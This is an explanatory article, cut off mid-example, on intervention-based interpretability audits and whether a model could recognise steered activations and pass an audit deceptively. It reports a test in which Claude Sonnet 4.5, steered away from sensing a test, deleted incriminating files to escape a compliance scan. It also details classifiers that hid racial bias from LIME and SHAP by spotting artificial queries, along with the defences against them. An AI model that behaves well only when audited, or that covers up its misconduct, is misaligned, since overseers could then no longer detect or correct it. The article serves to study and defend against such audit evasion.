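# Can a language model tell steered activations from natural ones, and could it use this to pass an interpretability audit?

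## What an intervention-based audit does and what it assumes

In an intervention-based audit, an auditor alters an AI model's inputs or internal activations and draws conclusions from how the model then behaves. Auditors of language models use this method because a model may recognise an ordinary test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and changing the activations offers a way around this problem. However, the altered state may be unlike any that the network produces by itself, in which case the resulting behaviour may reveal little about ordinary use. And if a model could tell an altered state from a natural one, it might in principle behave well only while somebody was altering it.

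### Activations and three ways to alter them

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a vector of numbers called the *activation*. In GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 1,600 entries. Every layer reads from a running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its own output to it. The model turns the final state of the stream into a prediction of the next token. A change to the stream at one layer can therefore affect everything that later layers compute.

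Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, exploited this in a very simple way. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first at a chosen layer, and added the scaled difference to the stream while the model continued some other prompt. After the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model went on with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The altered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This is *steering*. If *h* is the activation before the change, the steered activation is

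*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the *steering vector* and the factor α is the *steering strength*. A negative α pushes the model away from whatever *v* stands for, which is how an auditor suppresses a concept.

Later work usually uses many prompts instead of one pair of words, so *v* is the mean activation on prompts that express the concept minus the mean on prompts that do not. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which builds an audit method on such vectors, calls this difference in means the most widely used construction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The researchers added α*v* at layer 40, at every token position, and ran the model with α = 0 as a control. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between the two outputs had to come from the added vector.

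*Activation patching* replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activation at one place with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome" as the next word, that place carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Information that both prompts share, such as the language they are in, doesn't affect the comparison. The experimenter repeats the procedure for other places in the network.

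A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active *features* from a large set, then rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers label many of the features by looking at the texts that activate them. Anthropic's safety report on one of its language models, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, lists features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". An auditor can strengthen or remove a feature and replace the original activation with the rebuilt one. The rebuilt activation is only an approximation, so the replacement changes the activation somewhat even when the auditor edits nothing.

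### From an intervention to a claim about the model

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant at a company. It learns that a compliance scan may uncover its own misconduct, and that it can delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a log entry. Without steering, the model refused to delete them. Anthropic then made a steering vector from two sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation. When Anthropic steered the model away from the testing side, it deleted the files.

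An auditor can take the vector to stand for the model's representation of being in a test. Suppressing it turned a refusal into a deletion, so the auditor can infer that the refusal depended at least partly on that representation. The representation should be weak or absent when the model works unobserved, so the auditor can also infer that the model would be more likely to delete the files then. The last inference is the one that matters for safety, and it goes well beyond the experiment. The auditor observed the model only in a test, with a vector added, and treated that state as a substitute for the unobserved one.

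The stand-in is useful only if the altered state is close enough to one the model could reach by itself. A model's *natural distribution* is the distribution of activations it produces on real inputs without intervention. An activation outside this distribution, or very improbable under it, is *off-distribution*. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) write that such methods fundamentally assume the states they create are "realistic for the target model", and that researchers often leave this assumption untested. They mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen. In the file-deletion case, Anthropic acknowledged that the intervention might simply have degraded the model's reasoning. If so, the deletion shows what a mildly damaged model does, rather than what an undamaged model does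 when unobserved.

How close an altered activation must be to natural ones depends on the claim being made. Suppose the next step of the network multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and the change *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0. Then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so the output of that step is unchanged. The altered vector can be far from any natural one without affecting a conclusion about that output. Grant and colleagues therefore treat some departures from the natural distribution as harmless, and stress that the same departure can invalidate one claim but not another.

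The audit also assumes that the model does not respond to the alteration itself. The deletion should happen because the thought "this is a test" is missing, not because some process in the network detects interference. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) describes a stronger assumption, that the model cannot tell its activations have changed, and argues that evaluators rely on it, mostly without stating it. An audit does not need the stronger assumption, because the auditor's conclusion would still hold if the model could tell but behaved exactly as it would have if it could not.

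These two assumptions are related but not equivalent. A model can only respond to an alteration that leaves some trace, so a perfectly natural state would satisfy both. But an unnatural state may distort behaviour even if nothing in the network tracks the interference. Perfect naturalness is also a poor goal for an auditor. If the two landmark prompts have the same number of tokens, an experimenter can replace the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, with the stream from the Louvre run. Everything downstream is then natural, but the model answers "Paris" as it did in the Louvre run, and the experimenter learns almost nothing. A patch is informative when it is partial, but a partial patch combines pieces of two runs that may never occur together. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from a second prompt tends to take a model less far off-distribution than setting activations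 to zero. Patching is therefore the better choice, but it doesn't guarantee a natural state.

### Four questions inside "can the model tell?"

Whether a model can tell steered activations from natural ones sounds like a single question. It is really four:

1. Could a statistician outside the model, who sees the activations, separate steered from natural ones?
2. Do the model's later layers register the difference?
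3. Can the model report it?
4. Does the model act on it?

The statistician's problem has a textbook solution under simple conditions, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa work through. Suppose that natural activations at the steered location scatter in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a mean μ(*x*) for prompts like *x*, with covariance matrix Σ, and that the statistician knows *v*. Steering shifts the whole cloud by α*v*. The best test computes the score *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h*′ − μ(*x*)) and declares the activation steered if the score exceeds a threshold. Its power depends on one quantity,

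SNR = α√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

which is the shift in the score, in units of its standard deviation. For a statistician who accepts 5% false alarms, these formulas imply that the test catches about 26% of steered activations when the SNR is 1 and about 91% when it is 3. Direction matters as much as length here. A short push along a direction in which natural activations barely vary stands out clearly, while a much longer push along a direction of wide natural variation may not. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so the formula is a guide to what to expect and no more.

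The statistician's success is little evidence that the model can detect steering. The model isn't given μ(*x*), Σ or *v*, and its weights may discard the difference that the statistician uses, as they do when *Wv* = 0. A change in later layers isn't enough to show detection either, because any steering that works changes them. If an experimenter steers a model towards "London", later layers will carry information about London, but they would also do so after a prompt about London. To detect the steering, they have to compute something that differs between these two cases.

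A model can report steering only if this signal affects what it says, but its words alone are weak evidence of the signal. A model that readily agrees that something feels odd will score well on steered trials without detecting anything, so experimenters also count how often it claims to notice an injection when there was none.

A model may be able to report an intervention without being able to act on it, or the reverse. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. When they steered five of these towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering worked more often on all five than on the same models without the extra training. The classifiers that hid racial bias from LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a classifier by varying its inputs, could not report anything, but they still treated artificial inputs differently from real ones.

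Each case below answers one or more of these questions. Measurements of how far interventions move activations, and a proof about which states a prompt can reach, mainly address the statistician's question. The concept injection experiments in Claude, open-weight models and Google's Gemma 3 27B concern reports and the layers that produce them. Results from the seven fine-tuned models link reports to behaviour. The LIME and SHAP attack, the self-corrections of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the audits that use steering to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly concern behaviour.

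### Misleading results without deception

An audit can go wrong even if the model doesn't react to the auditor. The most ordinary reason is a poor steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect of steering varies with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of this unreliability to the activation differences that are averaged to make a vector. When these differences point in inconsistent directions, their average is a poor approximation to the behaviour it should represent. An auditor who suppresses such a vector and sees no misconduct has weak grounds for trusting the model, because the intervention may not have affected the behaviour it targeted.

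Redundancy can also make an attention head look much less important than it is. Attention heads move information between token positions, and some do little until an experimenter disables another head, then take over its task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

An experiment that comes out as predicted for the wrong reason is more troubling for an auditor. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes and has one unit that stays silent on every natural input. When they added the difference between the class means to inputs of one class, the network switched to the other class, as an auditor would expect if the vector represented the class. But for one of the two inputs, the switch ran entirely through the normally silent unit, a route they call a hidden pathway. This toy network has no goals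 and no representation of an audit, yet the intervention still gave a false picture of how it normally reaches that decision.

Patching one component at a time can also fail to separate rival hypotheses about how a model computes its answer, a problem that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) describes mathematically. Suppose component A, with output *a*, feeds component B, with output *b*. Both outputs are normally 0, and B copies A unless the experimenter overwrites it. One hypothesis is that the model's answer is *b*, and a rival is that it is *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*). Patching only A makes *b* = *a*, and patching only B leaves *a* = 0, so the extra term is zero in both cases and no single patch can separate the hypotheses. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 together does separate them, because the answer is then 2 under the first and 3 under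 the second. For idealised linear links between components and hypotheses with terms up to cubic, single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space untested with two components and 71.4% with five.

Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on real models (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models) and found that single patches had some sensitivity to a cubic interaction in all of them. But in 171 runs, patching both components at once made the interaction predicted from the link between them more than ten times as visible, in mean square. For one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the researchers also ran the combinations that single patching leaves out. Changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so for that pair the single-patch measurement was still a good estimate in the other combinations.

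## Classifiers that hid racial bias from LIME and SHAP

An audit can also fail because somebody designed the model to pass it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with classifiers that read a row of facts about a person and return a decision such as "high risk" or "low risk". These classifiers, which are far simpler than language models, decided real cases purely by race or gender but looked harmless under LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods for finding out which facts a classifier relies on. Both methods alter a classifier's inputs, not its activations, so the result is only an analogy for steering, though it is a complete example of a model that behaves well only under audit.

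### How the two methods explain a decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one decision at a time and needs nothing from the classifier except answers. Starting from the case *x*, LIME generates many altered copies *z*, asks the classifier *f* for its answer on each, and fits a simple model *g*, usually a linear one, to those answers. The fit minimises

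Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the altered copies. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, so nearby copies count most. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, for example the number of features with a non-zero weight. The fitted weights are the explanation: the feature with the largest weight, positive or negative, mattered most for this decision.

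Ribeiro and colleagues showed why this is useful with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed this, because the classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training.

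SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, split a prediction into contributions from its *M* features,

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_*M*

where φ₀ is the average prediction when nothing is known about the case. To find a feature's contribution, imagine revealing the features one by one, note how much the prediction moves when this one appears, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these averages, called Shapley values, satisfy three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

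The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, obtains these values from the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME. It drops the penalty Ω and weights each query by the number *s* of features that it keeps from the original case:

π = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*)]

Here C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features out of *M*. With seven features, a query that keeps one or six of them has ten times the weight of a query that keeps three or four. Some of SHAP's most heavily weighted queries are therefore almost identical to the real case.

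### Why the queries look artificial

For data in tables, LIME typically makes altered copies of a record by adding random noise to each feature independently. A copy can therefore have a fractional or negative number of prior offences, and the noise ignores how age, criminal record and time in jail are related. When Slack and colleagues projected real records and LIME's copies onto two dimensions, the two groups were visibly different. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) reports the same mismatch, with long tails in the real records and a compact, roughly round cloud of LIME's copies.

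SHAP has a different problem. Most classifiers cannot process a row with missing values, so SHAP has to fill in the features that a query leaves out. Ideally it would use values that are plausible given the features it keeps, but that is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee's practical approximation treats the features as independent. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset with house sizes and prices. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP keeps the size and fills in prices from other houses in the data, many of them low. Large houses with very low prices hardly exist, so these queries are recognisable as artificial even though each value is ordinary on its own.

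A classifier that wasn't built to deceive answers such queries as it would any others, and the explanation may be only slightly wrong. The oddity of the queries becomes a serious weakness when the classifier's owner has a reason to exploit it.

### Two rules in one classifier

Slack and colleagues imagined an owner who wants to use a biased classifier for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Regulators may send it queries, but they can't inspect how it works. The owner therefore submits a classifier *e* that combines a biased rule *f* with an innocuous rule ψ:

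- *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case
- *e*(*x*) = ψ(*x*) otherwise

A small example shows how this affects the linear fit. Let *r* be 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else, and let *u* be an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. The biased rule outputs *r* and the innocuous rule outputs *u*. Suppose LIME queries all four combinations equally often, and noise in some other feature, such as age, makes every query recognizable as artificial.

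| Race *r* | Irrelevant feature *u* | Answer of the biased rule alone | Answer of the combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the biased rule alone, the best linear fit is *g* = *r*, which puts all the weight on race. For the combined classifier, the best fit is *g* = *u*, which gives race a weight of exactly zero. LIME computes this fit correctly, and it perfectly describes the outputs LIME received, but those outputs don't reflect how the classifier treats people.

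If the classifier mistakes some queries for real cases, race reappears in the explanation. Suppose it mistakes a share *p* of the queries, regardless of their values of *r* and *u*. The average answer to a query is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*u*, so the fit gives race a weight of about *p* and the irrelevant feature about 1 − *p*. Race ranks first only when *p* exceeds one half, so the ranking can flip abruptly while the weights change smoothly. At *p* = 0.2 the irrelevant feature still ranks first, but race has a weight of 0.2, which an auditor could notice by reading the weights as well as the ranking.

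SHAP is harder to mislead completely, because its contributions must add up to the prediction for the real person, which comes from the biased rule. Suppose that person has *r* = 1, and SHAP fills in missing features from a single background person with *r* = 0, *u* = 0 and a different criminal record. If the real person has *u* = 1, the biased and innocuous rules give them the same answer, and SHAP gives *u* all the credit. If the real person has *u* = 0, the answer changes from 0 to 1 only when both race and criminal record match theirs, because a query that matches on only one of the two looks artificial. SHAP then gives half the credit to race and half to criminal record, which played no part in the decision, so the explanation understates the role of race but doesn't hide it completely.

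### Results on three datasets

The experiments used three datasets. The first contains records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their scores from COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Communities and Crime* describes 1,994 American communities, and *German Credit* describes 1,000 loan applicants. Slack and colleagues wrote the biased rules by hand and made them as extreme as possible. The COMPAS rule labelled defendants high risk if and only if their records listed them as African American. The rule for communities used the white share of the population, and the rule for loans used gender.

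The innocuous rule for loans used the applicant's loan rate as a percentage of income. For the other two datasets, the researchers added one or two random features unrelated to race. When they added two, the rule output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing and explained the decisions on those cases.

| Dataset | Innocuous feature first under LIME | Innocuous feature first under SHAP | Agreement with the biased rule, LIME version | Agreement with the biased rule, SHAP version |
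|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The figures for first place come from the versions with a single innocuous feature. In one COMPAS explanation, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the random feature's weight went from 0 to 0.42. Race was no more likely than any other feature to appear in second or third place, so reading further down LIME's list would not have helped reveal the bias. With two random features, SHAP ranked race below first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that contributions add up, which spreads credit over several features when no single one accounts for the prediction.

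The agreement columns show how often the combined classifier gave the same answer as the biased rule on real cases. Against LIME, it applied the biased rule to every real case. Against SHAP, it gave some real people the innocuous answer because it mistook them for queries. The random feature in the COMPAS experiment matches the biased answer about half the time by chance, so 9% disagreement implies that the classifier mistook roughly 18% of real defendants for queries. An owner who wants to hide from SHAP therefore has to give up some of the discrimination, though how much is uncertain. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, ran the same kind of attack against SHAP, agreement was 91–93% on COMPAS and 83% on German Credit, close to the original figures, but 97–99% on Communities and Crime instead of 75%.

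Hiding race depended on how well the classifier could tell queries from real cases. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier recognises most artificial inputs and rarely mislabels real ones. LIME still detected race at low scores but became very easy to mislead above about 0.8. SHAP began to miss race at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate classifier could hide race completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found nearly the same pattern, with LIME failing sharply above 0.75 and SHAP declining from about 0.5.

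Classifiers built to deceive LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings of the targeted method did not stop the deception. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied the width σ over a wide range or measured distance differently, and the attack on SHAP still worked when they changed the number of background cases from 10 to 5 or 15. Adjusting one method's settings is therefore a weak safeguard, because the classifier can still recognise the queries, and it is better to switch to a method that uses a different kind of query.

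A much simpler check would have exposed these particular classifiers. They decided real cases almost entirely by race or gender, and the bias was absent only on made-up records. A regulator who submitted real records and counted the decisions for each group would therefore have seen a very large gap. This count is less informative for a realistic classifier, whose decisions may differ between groups because the groups differ in income or criminal record. Auditors want LIME and SHAP to separate the influence of race or gender from that of such factors, so it matters whether the methods can be repaired.

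### Queries that resemble real cases

An obvious fix is to test the classifier on more realistic descriptions of people. Saito and colleagues replaced LIME's random noise with CTGAN, a generator for tabular data that is trained to produce rows a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They also used the second network to discard the least realistic rows. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators. The most successful, TreeEnsemble, builds a set of random decision trees from the data and fills in a new row by following paths through them, which preserves some of the dependencies between features.

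Both teams tested two kinds of adversary, one designed for ordinary LIME queries and the other for queries from the generator that the auditor actually used. For the attack with one innocuous feature, the table gives the share of cases in which the sensitive feature came first in the explanation. A higher share is better for the auditor.

| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | CTGAN, adversary expects LIME | CTGAN, adversary expects CTGAN | TreeEnsemble, adversary expects LIME | TreeEnsemble, adversary expects TreeEnsemble |
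|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |

The repair worked almost perfectly on COMPAS, even against an adversary who knew about it, but it failed on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because of how the data is structured. The dataset has about 100 features, and many are shares of a whole, such as the percentages of white, Asian and other residents, which must add up to 100%. A generator is unlikely to reproduce such strict relations, and a row that violates them is easy to recognise.

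Ranking first is a demanding criterion with so many features, though. With CTGAN, the white share of the population ranked among the top ten features in 84% of communities, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME. An auditor who already has reason to suspect a particular feature could use that signal. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also point out that an auditor doesn't need to succeed on every case, since a few explanations that name race would be enough to arouse suspicion.

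The repair helped SHAP less. Against an adversary who expected ordinary SHAP queries, TreeEnsemble raised the share of COMPAS cases with race in first place from 43% to 93%. When the adversary expected TreeEnsemble, the share fell to 20%. SHAP builds each query by combining features of the real person with features of another row, and even if both rows are realistic, the combination may not be. IME, which also estimates Shapley values but by averaging many substitutions of real values, did better without any repair. It put race first in 77% of COMPAS cases and gender first in 67% of German Credit cases, but it put the white share of the population first in only 7.5% of communities.

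Better queries can also change the explanations of classifiers that weren't built to fool an audit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that LIME's explanations changed a lot with the new generators, while those of SHAP and IME barely changed. The new explanations aren't necessarily worse. Saito and colleagues measured how often a classifier gives the same answer to other cases that share the features an explanation picks out, and LIME with CTGAN scored about as well as ordinary LIME (73% against 71% on COMPAS). But an auditor who adopts a new generator can't assume that the results are comparable with those of earlier audits. The auditor also needs data to train the generator, which is why Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

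### Combining LIME and SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit a difference in when LIME and SHAP fail. LIME still works against a mediocre detector of artificial queries but fails suddenly as the detector improves, while SHAP begins to fail earlier but more slowly. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies the two values for each feature, so a feature ranks high only if both methods give it a high value. On COMPAS, SHLIME identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and the rate declined gradually after that.

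This is modest evidence for a defence. The adversaries in the experiment targeted either LIME or SHAP, and none targeted the product of the two, as Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains honest classifiers well. If an attack drives LIME's weight for race to zero, as in the COMPAS explanation above, the product is zero whatever the SHAP weight is. An auditor who compared the two lists instead would see that race appears in only one. That difference would be a good reason to look more closely, but it would not prove deception, because LIME and SHAP can also give different explanations of honest classifiers.

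### Checking answers against real neighbours

Carmichael and Scheirer looked for signs that the classifier was treating queries differently from real people, instead of trying to make the queries harder to recognise. If a query closely resembles several real people who all received "high risk", an answer of "low risk" is suspicious. A single such answer may have an innocent explanation, but a classifier with a separate rule for queries will produce many.

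The auditor first collects real cases and records the classifier's answer to each. For any further input, the method finds the nearest real cases and computes

score = *d*_other / (*d*_other + *d*_same)

where *d*_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer and *d*_other the typical distance to neighbours with a different one. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer fits its surroundings. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25 and the answer looks out of place.

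*CAD-Detect* (CAD stands for conditional anomaly detection) compares the scores of the explanation method's queries with those of real cases that the auditor has set aside. In effect, it reports deception if the average score is lower on the queries by more than a threshold. Across the three datasets, SHAP's queries produced drops between 0.12 and 0.25 for deceptive classifiers and no drop above 0.00 for the others. Any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 therefore catches all of these deceptive classifiers without a false alarm.

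For LIME, the drops ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 with deception and from 0.07 to 0.11 without it, so the two groups were barely separated. Carmichael and Scheirer could still tell them apart perfectly, but only with a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12, which they identified from the results themselves. An auditor who has to choose the threshold beforehand can't count on hitting such a narrow range. The unnatural queries that make the attack possible also make it hard to detect, because LIME's altered copies are so far from real data that even a non-deceptive classifier gives many answers that look out of place.

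A second procedure, *CAD-Defend*, is meant to recover a truthful explanation. It discards queries whose answers score too low, generates new ones until there are enough, and then lets LIME or SHAP fit its linear model as usual. This removes many of the answers that come from the innocuous rule. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the explanation's ranking of features matched the features the classifier used on real cases. For LIME on COMPAS, this measure was 0.31 without deception, fell to 0.10 under the attack with two random features, and returned to 0.31 with the defence. For SHAP the corresponding values were 0.29, 0.24 and 0.26, so the defence recovered only part of a smaller loss. The defence hardly changed the explanations of classifiers without a second rule, although selecting queries by their answers could in principle have distorted them.

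The method does not need much data. On COMPAS, the estimate of which answers are normal was nearly as good with a tenth of the available records, and the detection score stabilized at about 1,000 queries per explained case. But Carmichael and Scheirer note that realistic records can be expensive or difficult to collect, and that an owner may charge for each query. They advise auditors to spread out their queries, because a sudden burst could reveal the audit. They did not test an owner who deceives only some of the time, but they cite earlier work in which infrequent manipulation of explanations was hard to detect.

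## Measuring how far three common interventions move activations

The deceptive classifiers could recognise LIME and SHAP queries because both methods combine feature values that rarely occur together in real records. Intervening on a network's activations can create equally unusual combinations. Grant and colleagues proved that one simple kind of patching must sometimes create them, then measured how far three common interventions move activations in language models. They also worked out when such a move is harmless and when it produces the expected answer through a computation that the network never uses naturally.

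### The geometry of a patch

Suppose a network's activations have only two coordinates, and the natural ones fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural activations. An experimenter who replaces the first coordinate of (0, *r*) with the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) gets (*r*, *r*), which lies √(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 from the origin. This is about 41% farther out than any natural activation can be, although each coordinate is natural on its own.

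Most patches may still land inside the disc. If natural activations cover it evenly and the experimenter picks both activations at random, the patched activation falls outside with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%.

Grant and colleagues extended the proof to every other shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. In any other shape, some values occur separately but never together, and an experimenter who tries all possible patches will eventually combine them. The large houses with very low prices in the SHAP example are the same kind of combination. The proof only concerns which activations are possible, so even in a box, a patch can create a combination that is possible but extremely rare.

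### Three interventions in Llama and Alpaca

Grant and colleagues first measured mean-difference patching, which is steering with a difference in means and α = 1. They repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how a model tracks which items in a text belong together. The added vector should make the model swap two pairings. Grant and colleagues applied it in Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions, and compared the results with natural activations from texts in which the pairings were actually swapped. This comparison is fair because the intervention is supposed to imitate those activations.

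For the second intervention, they passed activations from layer 25 of the same model through a sparse autoencoder and compared 2,000 reconstructed activations with natural ones. They did not strengthen or remove any features, so any difference came from the reconstruction alone.

The third was Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (Boundless DAS), which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used in *Interpretability at Scale* to test hypotheses about how a language model solves a problem. They gave Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, an amount of money and two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and told it to answer "Yes" if the amount lay between them and "No" otherwise. One hypothesis was that Alpaca computes two yes-or-no values, whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "Yes" if both are true.

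If this is right, some part of the activation should carry each value, and an experimenter should be able to transplant it. With an amount of 9.50, the second value is false and the correct answer is "No". With 3.50 it is true. Moving that value from the second run into the first should therefore change the first answer to "Yes". But the value may not sit in any particular coordinate of the activation, so DAS first rotates the activation with a matrix *R*, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

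*ĥ* = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh*₁ + *DRh*₂]

Here *h*₁ comes from the run that the experimenter alters, *h*₂ comes from the other run, *I* is the identity matrix, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts *R*, which has 16.8 million entries in Alpaca, until the swaps change the answers as the hypothesis predicts. The "boundless" version also learns how many coordinates to swap.

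At the best layers and token positions, the swaps had the predicted effect at least 85% of the time, as often as Alpaca solved the original problem. Two rival hypotheses peaked at about 72%. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the two limits. However, *R* is trained only to make the swaps give the right answers, with no penalty for creating activations that Alpaca would never produce. The geometric argument gives a reason to expect some of these.

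Grant and colleagues compared the natural and altered activations with the *earth mover's distance*. If each set of activations is pictured as a heap of earth, this is the average distance the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other by the most efficient plan. It compares whole sets, so it can be small even when every individual activation has moved. For example, if two natural activations lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the intervention swaps them, each has moved by 2 but the earth mover's distance is 0.

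Two random samples of natural activations differ somewhat by chance, so Grant and colleagues measured the distance between two such samples as a baseline. For all three interventions, the distance between natural and altered activations exceeded this baseline. For mean-difference patching, they averaged the distance over all layers. They also plotted the activations from layer 10, where the distance was smallest, and the altered activations still differed visibly from the natural ones.

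These measurements show that the three methods move activations off-distribution, even when they change behaviour as intended. As Grant and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the original experiments reached wrong conclusions. Some interventions also depart less clearly from the natural distribution. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering, patching and added noise changed the length of Gemma 3's activations by at most 10%, and the altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Natural activations at the same positions varied about as much in length, and their cosine similarities with one another were mostly between 0.997 and 1.

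This is good evidence against a large disturbance, but cosine similarity and length can miss a small push in an unusual direction. The natural activations in this experiment were almost parallel, so a large shared component probably dominates the cosine. The cosine would then barely change after a small push that the statistician who knows Σ could easily detect.

### When the difference is harmless

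A change *v* with *Wv* = 0 doesn't affect the output of the next step, but it can still matter for claims about the parts of that step. Grant and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation changes neither output, but it changes the individual products of weights and inputs by 1, −1, 2 and −2. This would mislead an experimenter who wants to explain how each input contributes separately.

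Nonlinear steps in later layers can also stop a change from affecting the output. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, whose natural values lie between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. A patched value of 5 is far off-distribution but has the same effect as 1.5. Grant and colleagues call such a change a *harmless divergence*. It lies in the behavioural null-space, their term for the set of changes that leave the output the same for all the activations under consideration.

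A *pernicious divergence* is one that undermines the experimenter's conclusion, so whether a change counts as pernicious depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. If an intervention produces a behaviour by activating an unusual part of the network, the experimenter has found *a* pathway that can produce the behaviour, but would be mistaken to call it *the* pathway that the network uses. The first claim is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether steering can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but an auditor who steers a model to learn why it behaves as it does when unobserved needs something closer to the second.

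### A patch that works for the wrong reason

The small two-class network from the introduction shows how a pernicious divergence arises. Its input is an activation with four coordinates, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and it has three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

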